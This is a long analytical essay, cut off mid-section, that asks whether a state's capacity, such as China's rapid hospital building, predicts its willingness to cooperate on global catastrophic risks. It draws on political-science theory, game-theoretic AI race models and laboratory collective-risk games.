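# Does State Capacity Imply Willingness to Cooperate on Global Catastrophic Risks?

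## State capacity, willingness and the inference from one to the other

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out whatever it decides, including its ability to tax, administer, monitor and enforce. Political scientists use the idea to help explain economic growth, civil conflict and the consolidation of democracy. It also appears, usually unnamed, in arguments about global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could kill or gravely harm people worldwide, such as a severe pandemic, nuclear war or loss of control over advanced AI. People who make these arguments infer what a state would do from what it can do. They suppose that a government able to lock down a city or make an industry comply would be a good partner against a danger that threatens everyone.

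China is the usual example. *Favoring China in the AI race*, an undated forum post, describes a world in which many actors deploy powerful AI at once and the hard problem is stopping companies from cutting corners. The writer argues that China may be better than Western countries at solving such problems within its borders because the state owns many companies, either outright or through layers of funds. China has less research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. But it might expand that work faster at the critical moment because it has more control over what people work on and a better record with "major projects like controlling COVID". The writer therefore asks whether outsiders should favour China in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but grants that the drawbacks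 of Chinese leadership may outweigh the gains.

The argument for favouring China may well be partly right. Even *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post hostile to Chinese leadership, allows that state control could reduce racing between Chinese projects, though it judges the effect "relatively weak". But control over companies makes AI safer only if the government wants them to be careful, and the argument has no premise about that. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread that DMMF started tries to supply one, suggesting that China "might actually be a better steward of our global safety" than the United States. The commenter cites the leadership's apparent concern about climate change, Xi Jinping's talk of a common destiny for humanity, and Chinese films in which China saves the world.

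The same step from "can" to "would" was easy to take in early 2020, when Wuhan built a hospital for coronavirus patients in ten days. The American television host Trevor Noah told his viewers, "There's no other country that can do anything that fast," which China Daily's *Rapid action taken in city pays dividends* (2020) repeated approvingly. Dezeen's *China building 1,000-bed hospital in 10 days to treat coronavirus* (2020) quoted Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, who credited an authoritarian country's "top down mobilisation". Both remarks are fair as comments on capacity.

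On 30 January 2020, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), praised the speed of China's response to the coronavirus and its "commitment to transparency and to supporting other countries", as UNifeed's *WHO / Coronavirus International Emergency* (2020) records. In the full speech he also congratulated the government on its progress in protecting "their own people and the people of the world". MERICS's *WHO has Chinese characteristics*, a sceptical commentary, called this praise a blow to the WHO's credibility but credited Beijing with building hospitals "in days". The critic and the admirer agreed about the hospitals but disagreed about China's candour and concern for others, and the hospitals are little evidence of either.

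### Two kinds of state power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two senses in which a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". A Chinese emperor had nearly unlimited despotic power but rather little infrastructural power. He could order a subject's execution, but his officials might not be able to find the person. The reverse is true of a modern democracy, whose leaders cannot seize a rival's property on a whim but whose tax office has records of what everybody earns.

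Mann treated the two as independent dimensions and derived four ideal types from them, with rough historical examples.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

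Mann's "authoritarian" type is narrower than the ordinary category, which includes any state whose voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Many such states can barely collect taxes. Mann also doubted that despotism makes a state more effective. He thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for their despotic powers, and that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain.

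To build the Wuhan hospitals, China needed infrastructural power to put more than 4,000 workers and hundreds of machines on each of two sites, and despotic power to send them there without much argument. An expert interviewed by Michigan Public (2020) said the United States could build as fast in theory, but not in practice.

A government needs infrastructural power to make its laboratories, factories and ministries do what it has promised abroad. Despotic power lets leaders make decisions faster, including the decision to abandon an agreement, because leaders who can sign without consulting anyone can usually break the agreement the same way. Neither power determines whether leaders will want to keep an agreement or break it. A country's classification can also change. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a 2018 article on the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power comes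 to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime.

### How political scientists measure capacity

The standard recent index of state capacity comes from Hanson and Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021). The article defines state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: protecting against external threats, maintaining internal order, providing basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue. These functions depend on three dimensions of capacity. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend borders, and administrative capacity is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce.

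Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they estimate it from 21 indicators, among them tax revenue, the frequency of censuses, military spending and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. The data run from 1960 to 2015 and cover up to 163 countries in a given year. The statistical model treats every indicator as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity:

indicator = constant + (weight × capacity) + error

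with a separate constant and weight for each indicator. Hanson and Sigman tried versions with two and three hidden quantities as well, but only the single one gave stable results. The three dimensions, though distinct on paper, seem to rise and fall together. The resulting scores run from −2.31 to 2.96. They correlate strongly with the quality of a country's statistics (0.83) and of its bureaucracy (0.81), and hardly at all with the number of police officers per head (0.03), which should give pause to anyone who pictures a capable state as one with a great many policemen.

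Hanson and Sigman deliberately exclude despotic power from their definition of state capacity because it belongs to the political regime. They also avoid judging capacity by outcomes such as school enrolment or infant mortality, since a state may score badly because it could not do better or because it did not care to. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, likewise rejects measures based on output. Other indices are less strict. One described in Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022) also counts the rule of law and the public goods that support markets. Such an index already partly reflects the government's choices, so it is poorly suited to testing whether capacity predicts choices.

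One of Hanson and Sigman's validity tests comes close to international cooperation. Other researchers had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see how many would be sent back, and about 60 per cent were. Allowing for national income, Hanson and Sigman found that one extra point of capacity was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher. Capacity therefore predicts how well a state performs a small service for a foreigner. But returning a letter costs a government almost nothing and offends no domestic interest, so the test shows what capacity achieves when willingness is hardly in doubt. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a catalogue entry from November 2025, also confirms that the data stop in 2015, so the index is no guide to China or America today.

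### Four claims in one

"China built a hospital in ten days, so it would help with AI" runs together four claims about a state:

- Ability: it can carry out what it decides.
- Self-protection: it wants to keep itself and its people from harm.
- Willingness: it will bear a cost for an outcome it shares with other states.
- Benevolence: it cares about the welfare of others for its own sake.

The hospitals are excellent evidence that the Chinese state is able to act and decent evidence that it will act to protect itself. CSIS's *Coronavirus Update Rapid Construction of Medical Facilities* (2020) read the building programme as a sign of the government's urgency "in the face of popular discontent" and a fast-moving virus. Similarly, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026) reported that the Chinese authorities take the risk of advanced AI escaping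 human oversight seriously enough to plan for it, while regarding the technology as governable. That is a reason to expect precautions inside China.

A state's desire to protect itself makes it willing to cooperate only under certain conditions. The absence of smallpox is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whether or not it helped to produce it. Even a state that badly wants to be safe may therefore free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving other countries to provide it. It may instead prefer a defence that protects only itself, such as a closed border or a private stock of vaccine. High capacity could then even make it less cooperative, since it needs other countries less. Or it may turn down a bargain that would benefit it because a rival would benefit more, which scholars of international relations call a concern with relative gains.

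Willingness, on the other hand, does not require benevolence. Cooperation means adjusting one's conduct, at some sacrifice, in return for or in expectation of others doing the same. Two farmers may detest each other and care only about their own crops. They will still both pay to mend the dyke between their fields and the river if each would otherwise lose his harvest and neither can afford the work alone. Each needs a benefit larger than his share of the bill and some assurance that the other will not stop paying halfway.

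The forum post *The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad* describes China, Russia and their partners as a serious authoritarian threat but still favours trying hard to avoid an AI arms race with them. It argues that the danger of frantic AI development and the hostility of one's adversaries are "two unrelated variables". The two are logically independent, but in practice hostility makes an agreement harder to reach, because each side will suspect the other of cheating and demand more proof that it is not. This difficulty still does not make benevolence a requirement for cooperation.

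### Why more ability does not mean more willingness

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far evidence of ability can take us. Suppose that several states agree to halt some dangerous line of AI research. The chance that a given state delivers the cooperation it promised is

P(delivers) = P(willing) × P(able, given willing)

Suppose a state has a 0.1 chance of being willing to enforce the halt and, if willing, a 0.5 chance of being able to. The chance that it is both willing and able is then 0.05. If we learn that its regulators are far better than we had thought and raise the second number to 0.9, the product rises to 0.09, which is 1.8 times as large. The product would grow by the same factor at any other level of willingness (at 0.6, it goes from 0.30 to 0.54), so ability is valuable. But while the chance of willingness stays at 0.1, the product cannot exceed 0.1, however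 able the state is.

Capacity and willingness may go together, because capable states have more to lose from a catastrophe, have more resources to prevent one, and need not fear making promises they cannot keep. If capacity and willingness do go together, evidence that a state is able to cooperate should also raise P(willing). But this is a claim about how states behave, so it needs evidence from their behaviour. Multiplying the probabilities of ability and willingness cannot establish it, and neither can evidence of capacity such as a hospital. Greater capacity could also make a state less willing to cooperate, because it may be able to look after itself.

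People also infer hostility from capacity, and that inference deserves as much caution as inferring goodwill. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) reasons from China's success in innovation and political control to a "geopolitical and military challenge" that democracies must meet together. Prudent governments do plan for what a rival could do, whatever it intends. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that Americans who fear losing an AI race tend to wrongly count China's "resources as useful capabilities", and then treat those supposed advantages as a reason never to slow down.

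### What would count as evidence of willingness

An observation should raise our estimate of a state's willingness only to the extent that a willing state is more likely than an unwilling one to produce it. Almost any government with an epidemic in one of its largest cities and an angry public would want more hospital beds, so adding beds should barely change the estimate. Suppose instead that a willing state is four times as likely as an unwilling one to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories (another invented figure). If the state admits them, the odds that it is willing rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises P(willing) from 0.1 to about 0.31.

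Willingness therefore tends to show in acts that are too burdensome for an unwilling state to fake, which theorists call costly signals. For example, a state might pay for work that mostly benefits other countries, or promptly report an outbreak or accident it could have kept quiet. It might also accept verification, meaning checks that let one party see whether another is keeping an agreement. Compliance, meaning doing what it promised, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state may have promised only what it was going to do anyway. Compliance becomes informative when breaking the promise would have been profitable and hard to detect.

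Restraint also reveals more about a state's intentions when that state could have gone ahead. In the thread that DMMF began, someone who had spent almost a decade in China answered the "better steward" comment by pointing out that a state far behind in AI can profess restraint without giving anything up. That is a little too dismissive, because a declaration may bind a government later. The point about restraint applies equally to the United States, which leads in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Its capacity proves no more about its intentions than China's does.

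In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on advanced AI technologies and immediately began requiring exporters to register transfers. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can". Beijing could use the controls to keep dangerous models from spreading, under an agreement or on its own initiative, or to put pressure on its customers. A columnist in The Indian Express thinks the design makes more sense as a tool of control and leverage than as a safety measure alone (*China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*). The proposed controls add to China's capacity either way, but only how Beijing uses them could tell outsiders much about its willingness to cooperate.

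Formal models, laboratory games and cross-country statistics can help show when actors contribute to a shared result and whether capable states keep their promises more often than weak ones. The records of the Soviet Union, China and the United States on disease, weapons, the atmosphere and AI show what these capable states did when cooperation required them to give something up.

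## Formal models: when a capable state gains by cooperating

In a formal model, researchers assign payoffs to hypothetical states and work out what each state would do to maximize its payoff. Such a model can show which assumptions are needed to conclude that a capable state will cooperate, but it cannot show what the Chinese or US government wants. In most of the disputes below, the two sides disagree over a single assumption about payoffs.

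### What extra capacity adds

How much a state's capacity matters depends partly on how the efforts of different countries combine. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global public goods that depend on the single best effort, on the weakest link, or on the combined effort of all states (Barrett, *Why Cooperate?*). His examples include asteroids, polio and climate change (Carnegie Council, *Why Cooperate?*, 2007).

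Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one successful mission saves everybody and a second adds nothing. Suppose the mission costs $50 billion and the impact would cost a large country an expected $80 billion. The large country will launch whether or not anyone helps, while a country with half as much at stake will not. This is the strongest case for inferring useful action from capacity, though the launch is not really cooperation, since the large country asks nothing of anyone. The inference fails when several countries could each afford the mission, because each may wait for another to pay.

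Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, the country with the poorest vaccination programme, because a virus that survives there can spread back to the others. A capable state that has already vaccinated its own children can do more for eradication only by working abroad, where it has no authority, and it may prefer to go on protecting only itself.

Slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A capable state can cut more tonnes than a weak one, but it gets only part of the benefit. If it gets a fifth, self-interest will lead it to pay at most 20 cents for a cut worth a dollar to the world.

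Barrett devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states provide a good by *not* doing something. A halt to dangerous AI research would fit this category. One failure can spoil the result, as with polio eradication, but only a country able to build the system can break the halt. The weakest link in a moratorium is therefore likely to be a strong state, and the more capable it becomes, the more it must give up to comply.

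### Why large countries pay more than their share

In the 1960s many Americans thought that their country paid too large a share of NATO's costs, and some attributed this to American moral superiority. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) offered a different explanation in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence and both benefit from whatever either buys.

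In an invented example, a unit of defence costs 4. The value of another unit to Big Atlantis starts at 12 and falls by 1 with each unit the alliance already has. For Little Atlantis, it starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 with each unit. Big Atlantis stops buying at 8 units, where another unit is worth only its cost. Another unit is then worth just 2 to Little Atlantis, so it buys nothing, although it would have bought 4 units alone. The alliance also buys too little, because a ninth unit would be worth nearly 6 to the two allies together and cost 4, but neither has a reason to pay for it.

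This outcome is extreme because the model ignores how each country's existing sacrifices affect what it will spend next. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that when those effects are included, the small ally pays something, but still less than its share. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, they found a rank correlation of 0.49 between national income and the percentage of it spent on defence. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was using troops against the independence movement in Angola, a purely national purpose. Larger members of the United Nations were also better at paying their assessed contributions.

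Olson and Zeckhauser found two situations in which an alliance's large members need not pay a disproportionate share. The first is all-out war or extreme insecurity, when countries may keep up their own efforts however much their allies do, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. If governments came to fear a pandemic or an AI system as they fear invasion, they might free ride less. The second is when members agree to split the cost of each additional unit by fixed percentages. NATO paid for its pipelines and depots this way, and the same countries, with the same capacities, behaved differently than they did without such an agreement. The smaller members tended to contribute larger percentages of their incomes, although they also gained more from the construction.

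The dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives Olson's phrase for the usual pattern, the "exploitation of the great by the small". The pattern has not held everywhere. *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action* (Kwon, 1998) found that economic size no longer predicted contributions to international organisations by the 1970s, and argued that large industrial countries had less incentive to contribute than before. Zeckhauser later defended the theory with the case of the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, in which Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep production cuts to keep the price up. Both findings fit the model, because a "large" member in the model is one that places a high absolute value on the good, and national income is only a proxy for that. A rich and well-run state that did not much value the good would contribute little.

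### What rulers gain from public goods

The models so far represent each state as a single actor with a single budget. In practice, rulers make the decisions, and they may gain little from what benefits their country. Two well-known theories differ on whether a secure autocrat has good reasons to provide public goods.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) uses the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects apparently preferred his regular taxes to the raids of roving bandits. A bandit who settles down and expects to stay has a reason to help his victims prosper, because he will tax what they earn. Olson calls this an encompassing interest and measures it by the share of any extra national income that the ruler receives. A ruler who receives one-third will spend on public goods until the last dollar he spends raises national income by three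 dollars, one of which he gets back.

An autocrat of this kind has selfish reasons to control epidemics and prevent industrial disasters at home, but his encompassing interest stops at the border. Olson's arithmetic can be extended to a global public good. If a fifth of the world's benefit falls in the autocrat's country and he receives a third of that, he receives one-fifteenth of the total, so he stops paying once another dollar would bring the world less than $15. A democratic majority keeps paying somewhat longer, because it earns market income as well as collecting taxes. If it receives two-thirds of the country's gain, it stops at $7.50, while the efficient stopping point for the world is $1.

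Olson's ruler is also an idealisation, as Olson knew. Autocrats also want military power, prestige and territory, and pursuing these consumed a large part of the Soviet Union's national output. A ruler who worries only about surviving the next year gains by seizing whatever he can. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) makes the more basic objection that the argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. This seriously limits the theory's use in predicting what a particular autocrat will do, since the whole theory assumes he wants more revenue in the future.

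Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), gives a bleaker account. A leader keeps power by satisfying a winning coalition, the supporters he cannot do without. They come from the selectorate, which is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. He can reward the coalition with private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, or with public goods that everyone enjoys. If he has $100 million to spend and a coalition of 1,000, he can give each member $100,000, which few would exchange for a better public health service. If he needs ten million supporters, he can give each only $10, and the better health service is worth more to them. On this theory, an autocrat with a small coalition will neglect public goods even if his state can supply them.

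Olson and the selectorate theorists also disagree about the effect of time in office. Olson thought that a ruler who expected to stay in power for a long time would look after his country better. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2026) finds that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they hold power. Its explanation is that a leader gradually learns which supporters he likes and replaces the others. Those who remain expect to keep their places, so he can keep their loyalty with smaller rewards. The effect is small compared with the differences between political systems, and it appears in democracies too, but it still counts against the hope that a secure autocrat will govern for the long term. Both sides agree that democracies usually have the stronger incentive to provide public goods.

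Both the evidence for selectorate theory and its formal argument are disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, pointed out that the theory's measure of coalition size is closely correlated with democracy, and that the original statistical method amounted to leaving democracy out of the analysis. When they put it back, 33 of 70 published coefficients lost statistical significance or changed sign. Siverson and Smith, who helped devise the theory, accepted the criticism of the method, but they and their colleagues presented new tests and maintained that coalition size does predict public goods. Arena and Nicoletti show that, without some peculiar modelling choices, the formal argument does not clearly predict that leaders of inclusive regimes will rely on public goods.

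China is an awkward case for selectorate theory. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, argue that the theory implies communist states should resemble North Korea, whereas China and Vietnam combined narrow rule with fast growth and large reductions in poverty. They say the theory fails partly because it groups health care and roads with political freedoms, so it cannot describe a government that provides the roads but withholds the freedoms. They add that the coalition's membership matters as well as its size, since a small group may want development.

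In *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, Cao and Ward (2015) add state capacity to the theory. They argue that a government will provide public goods only if its winning coalition is large enough, its capacity great enough and its regime durable enough. Their data on air pollution fit this version better than the original theory, and democracies with high capacity and stable regimes controlled pollution better than autocracies did. On this evidence, high capacity does not make up for a small winning coalition or an unstable regime. But much of the harm from air pollution falls on the country that produces it, so these results are less direct evidence of whether a government would make sacrifices for foreigners.

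### Rivalry and relative gains

Two states that could each build a dangerous technology face a problem that neither theory of rulers addresses, because each state's best choice depends on what the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in two versions. In the first, there is no risk of disaster. In the second, if either state races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would reduce each state's payoff by 10. This lowers every expected payoff by 2, except the one for mutual restraint. All the numbers are invented.

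| This state | Its rival | No disaster risk | Shared disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 |
| Pauses | Races | 0 | −2 |

Without the disaster risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing has a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. With the risk, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause.

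Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters for international agreements. Barrett (1999) notes that players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with no authority over them, fail to secure the collective good. His later article *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016) finds that states struggle to enforce agreements but coordinate their actions fairly easily, which is all a stag hunt requires. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, overestimate the gains from racing, underestimate the dangers, and overlook how racing makes the rival more likely to race.

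Rivals may also reject a deal that would leave both of them better off. Let a state's utility from a deal be

U = a − k × b

where a is its own gain, b is its rival's gain and k is how much the rival's gain troubles it. The state accepts only if U is above zero, which means only if k is below a/b. If a pact brings State A a gain of 6 and State B a gain of 9, State A refuses once k exceeds 6/9, or about 0.67. State B would accept up to a k of 1.5. An equal split of 7.5 each would raise State A's limit to 1. If both states have a k of 1 or more, no split will satisfy them both.

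Political scientists argued about the size of k through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used a similar formula based on the gap between the two states' gains, and argued that states must worry about this gap because no authority protects them if a partner later becomes an enemy. Snidal (1991) replied that the worry fades quickly as the number of states grows, since two partners who trade unequally may both gain on everyone else. His reply offers little reassurance about frontier AI, because the two leading states compare their gains mainly with each other's.

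Powell (1991) argued that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, these gains matter when a rival could benefit from turning them into military force, but not when the losses from war would be too great. His account is the most useful of the three because it makes k depend on how a rival could use a gain. For example, a government has little to fear if a rival's children become healthier, but much more if its weapons improve.

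A catastrophe that would strike both sides weakens the effect. If the same pact also spared each state an expected loss of 30, the gains would be 36 and 39, and State A's limit would rise from 0.67 to about 0.92. The larger the shared loss, the closer the limit comes to 1. The formula hardly makes sense for human extinction, since nobody would survive to benefit from a rival's loss. This reasoning fails if leaders think the disaster would hurt their rival more than themselves, or if they do not believe the risk is real.

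### How models of an AI race treat capability and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put rivalry and a shared disaster into one model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it in a compact form. The race runs as follows:

1. Each team has some level of capability, which it did not choose.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
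3. Safety slows a team down. The winner is the team with the highest score, which is its capability minus s.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. In a disaster everyone gets 0.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a distance d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the laggard prefers to lose as long as s is no greater than d/e. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster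 is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 per cent.

Even with no change in either team's character, the same gain in capability makes the race safer if it widens the leading team's advantage and more dangerous if it helps the trailing team narrow the gap.

The most surprising result is that information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the teams know neither capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. At that level, cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.01, a benefit that just balances the loss of safety. If both capabilities are public, safety equals the gap between them, which averages one-third. The average chance of disaster therefore rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. The risk rises because teams that know the race is close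 can see that a small cut in safety will decide it.

The model does not show that secrecy is safe, because it has a single round and nobody can respond to what a rival reveals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information can help or harm, depending on the conditions of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a moderate pace, because each can reward the other's restraint only if it can see it. Checks on what a rival is doing may therefore help an agreement in one setting and intensify a race in another, which matters for the AI verification schemes that a later section examines.

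*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) challenges the assumption that a wide lead is safe, because the state that has fallen behind may take greater risks to catch up. If a reckless laggard can cause a disaster without winning, which the 2016 model does not allow, the leader's caution will not be enough to prevent one. It also matters who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models repeated development rounds in which unsafe players move faster but bear the danger alone. A state that creates a global danger, by contrast, leaves most of the expected loss to others.

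More recent models differ on whether a shared catastrophe would restrain a self-interested state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a moratorium a safety level of 1 and racing a level of 0.85. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If everyone gets 0 in a disaster, racing is worth only 0.85 even to a state that is certain to win. When W is below 0.15, a state would therefore do better to lose safely than to win by racing, and self-interest alone can then favour a moratorium. But anyone who expects the winner to dominate the world will put W close to 1, which makes losing safely worth almost nothing.

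*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from investment theory, in which a firm usually does best to wait when uncertainty is great and a mistake would be costly. That theory assumes that a firm can lose no more than it invested, and that a firm that stays out loses nothing. Neither assumption holds for a catastrophe that strikes everyone. A state that is sure its rival will go ahead faces the danger whether or not it joins in, so its choice depends only on the prize. Likewise, in the lower rows of the table above, the state gets −1 for racing alongside the rival and −2 for standing aside. Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only if the state thinks that holding back will make the catastrophe less likely.

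Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, so whether racing continues depends heavily on how dangerous leaders believe the technology to be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. It adds that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

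### Bargaining, enforcement and trust

States that play the same game every year can sometimes cooperate despite the prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Agreements are easier to enforce when states put more value on future payoffs. In the version of the table without disaster risk, a state that cheats gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year, because its rival stops cooperating. Cheating leaves the state worse off overall if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's.

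Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that patience also makes agreements harder to reach. States first have to agree on terms, and better terms are worth more to a state that expects to live with them for a long time. An extra gain of 1 a year is worth 2 in total to a state that values each year half as much as the year before, but 10 to a state that values it nine-tenths as much, so the second state has much more reason to hold out. Two patient, stable governments may therefore spend years arguing over an agreement that both would keep.

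Cooperation is harder to enforce when the danger is global. A country can punish a trading partner by closing its market to that partner alone, but if it punishes a cheater by no longer contributing to a global public good, it harms every other country and itself. Future punishment is also useless if cheating leads to a catastrophe that nobody survives or gives the cheater a lead that nobody can reverse.

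Capacity gives a state some bargaining power, since a state that can protect itself can more easily walk away. But Olson and Zeckhauser found that large allies are often in a weak bargaining position. A large state values the shared good so highly that its threat to withdraw is hard to believe, and it gains little by pressing a small partner for more. The stronger state may therefore contribute more to get the same agreement.

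An agreement with good terms is still useless if nobody expects a state to honour it. Olson observed that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no independent court can hold him to them. He was writing about property and debts, but the same problem applies to treaties. Democracies also withdraw from agreements, though usually more slowly.

In his work on trust, Andrew Kydd studies how a state can show that it is willing to cooperate. Consider an unwilling state that gains 4 by exploiting a trusting partner and 2 by cooperating with it. Once trust has broken down, neither side gains anything. The two countries put a share x of what is at stake into a first round and the rest into a second. If the unwilling state cheats in the first round, it gets 4x. If it cooperates in the first round and cheats in the second, it gets 2x + 4(1 − x). Cheating in the first round is better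 for it only if x is above two-thirds.

A first step that risks a tenth of the stakes is therefore no evidence of willingness in this example, because an unwilling state would take it too. A larger step is better evidence, but it exposes a willing state to a greater loss if its partner is untrustworthy. Kydd looks for signals large enough to deter an unwilling state from sending them but small enough for a willing state to risk. A strong state can move first more safely because it can survive being cheated. But its concessions may put too little at risk to be strong evidence that it is willing.

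Sebastian Rosato, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), doubts that any of this can give a great power real confidence in a rival's intentions. These are inside leaders' heads, declarations may be lies, and a concession may come from weakness or calculation. Leaders also die or change their minds. He is probably right that a government can rarely be certain of a rival's intentions, especially ten years ahead, but cooperation does not always require certainty. In the game with a shared disaster risk, a state should pause if it thinks its rival more likely than not to do the same, and a smaller temptation to cheat would lower that threshold. States can also divide an agreement into steps and stop if the other side does. Rosato's argument is strongest where one undetected betrayal would be fatal.

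In all these models, capacity changes what a state can contribute and the terms on which it can bargain, but its effect on willingness to cooperate depends on the payoffs. Greater capacity can lead a country to deflect an asteroid for everyone's benefit. It can also mean that a state gives up more by obeying a moratorium, or bring a state that is behind close enough to its rivals to join a race. Even where the payoffs favour cooperation, a state may hold back because it doubts that its partner will cooperate or that the danger is real. Experiments on threshold games, in which everyone loses unless the group contributes enough, show how people behave when they have those doubts.

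## Laboratory games and survey experiments on averting shared losses

When a government fails to help with a common danger, outsiders can seldom tell whether it was unwilling or unable. In a laboratory, the experimenter can rule out inability by giving every player enough money to prevent the disaster. If a group still fails, the cause must be what its members wanted, what they expected of one another, or how well they coordinated.

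### A target every group could afford

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experiments copied. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever money they have left. If the fund falls short, they run a known risk of losing all of that money.

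The six players have €240 in total, and the target is half of that, €120. They can reach it if everyone pays €2 in each of the ten rounds, which leaves each player with €20. The table compares this with what a player would keep on average if nobody paid anything.

| Risk of losing everything | Kept if all pay their share | Kept on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
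| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the players did better by refusing to pay, and at 50 per cent they had nothing to gain on average by paying, so the failures at those levels are what we would expect from self-interested players. The failures at 90 per cent are more troubling, because half the groups narrowly missed the target even though each player stood to gain €16 on average from success. A player who suspects that the others will fall short has good reason to stop paying, because contributions to a failed fund are wasted. A group can therefore fail even if all its members would gladly have paid their share of a successful effort.

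### When some players are richer

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) kept the €120 target, set the risk of loss at 50 per cent and made some players richer than others in some of the groups. A computer chose everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 a round from each player. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Both kinds of group then had €36 in the fund and needed another €84.

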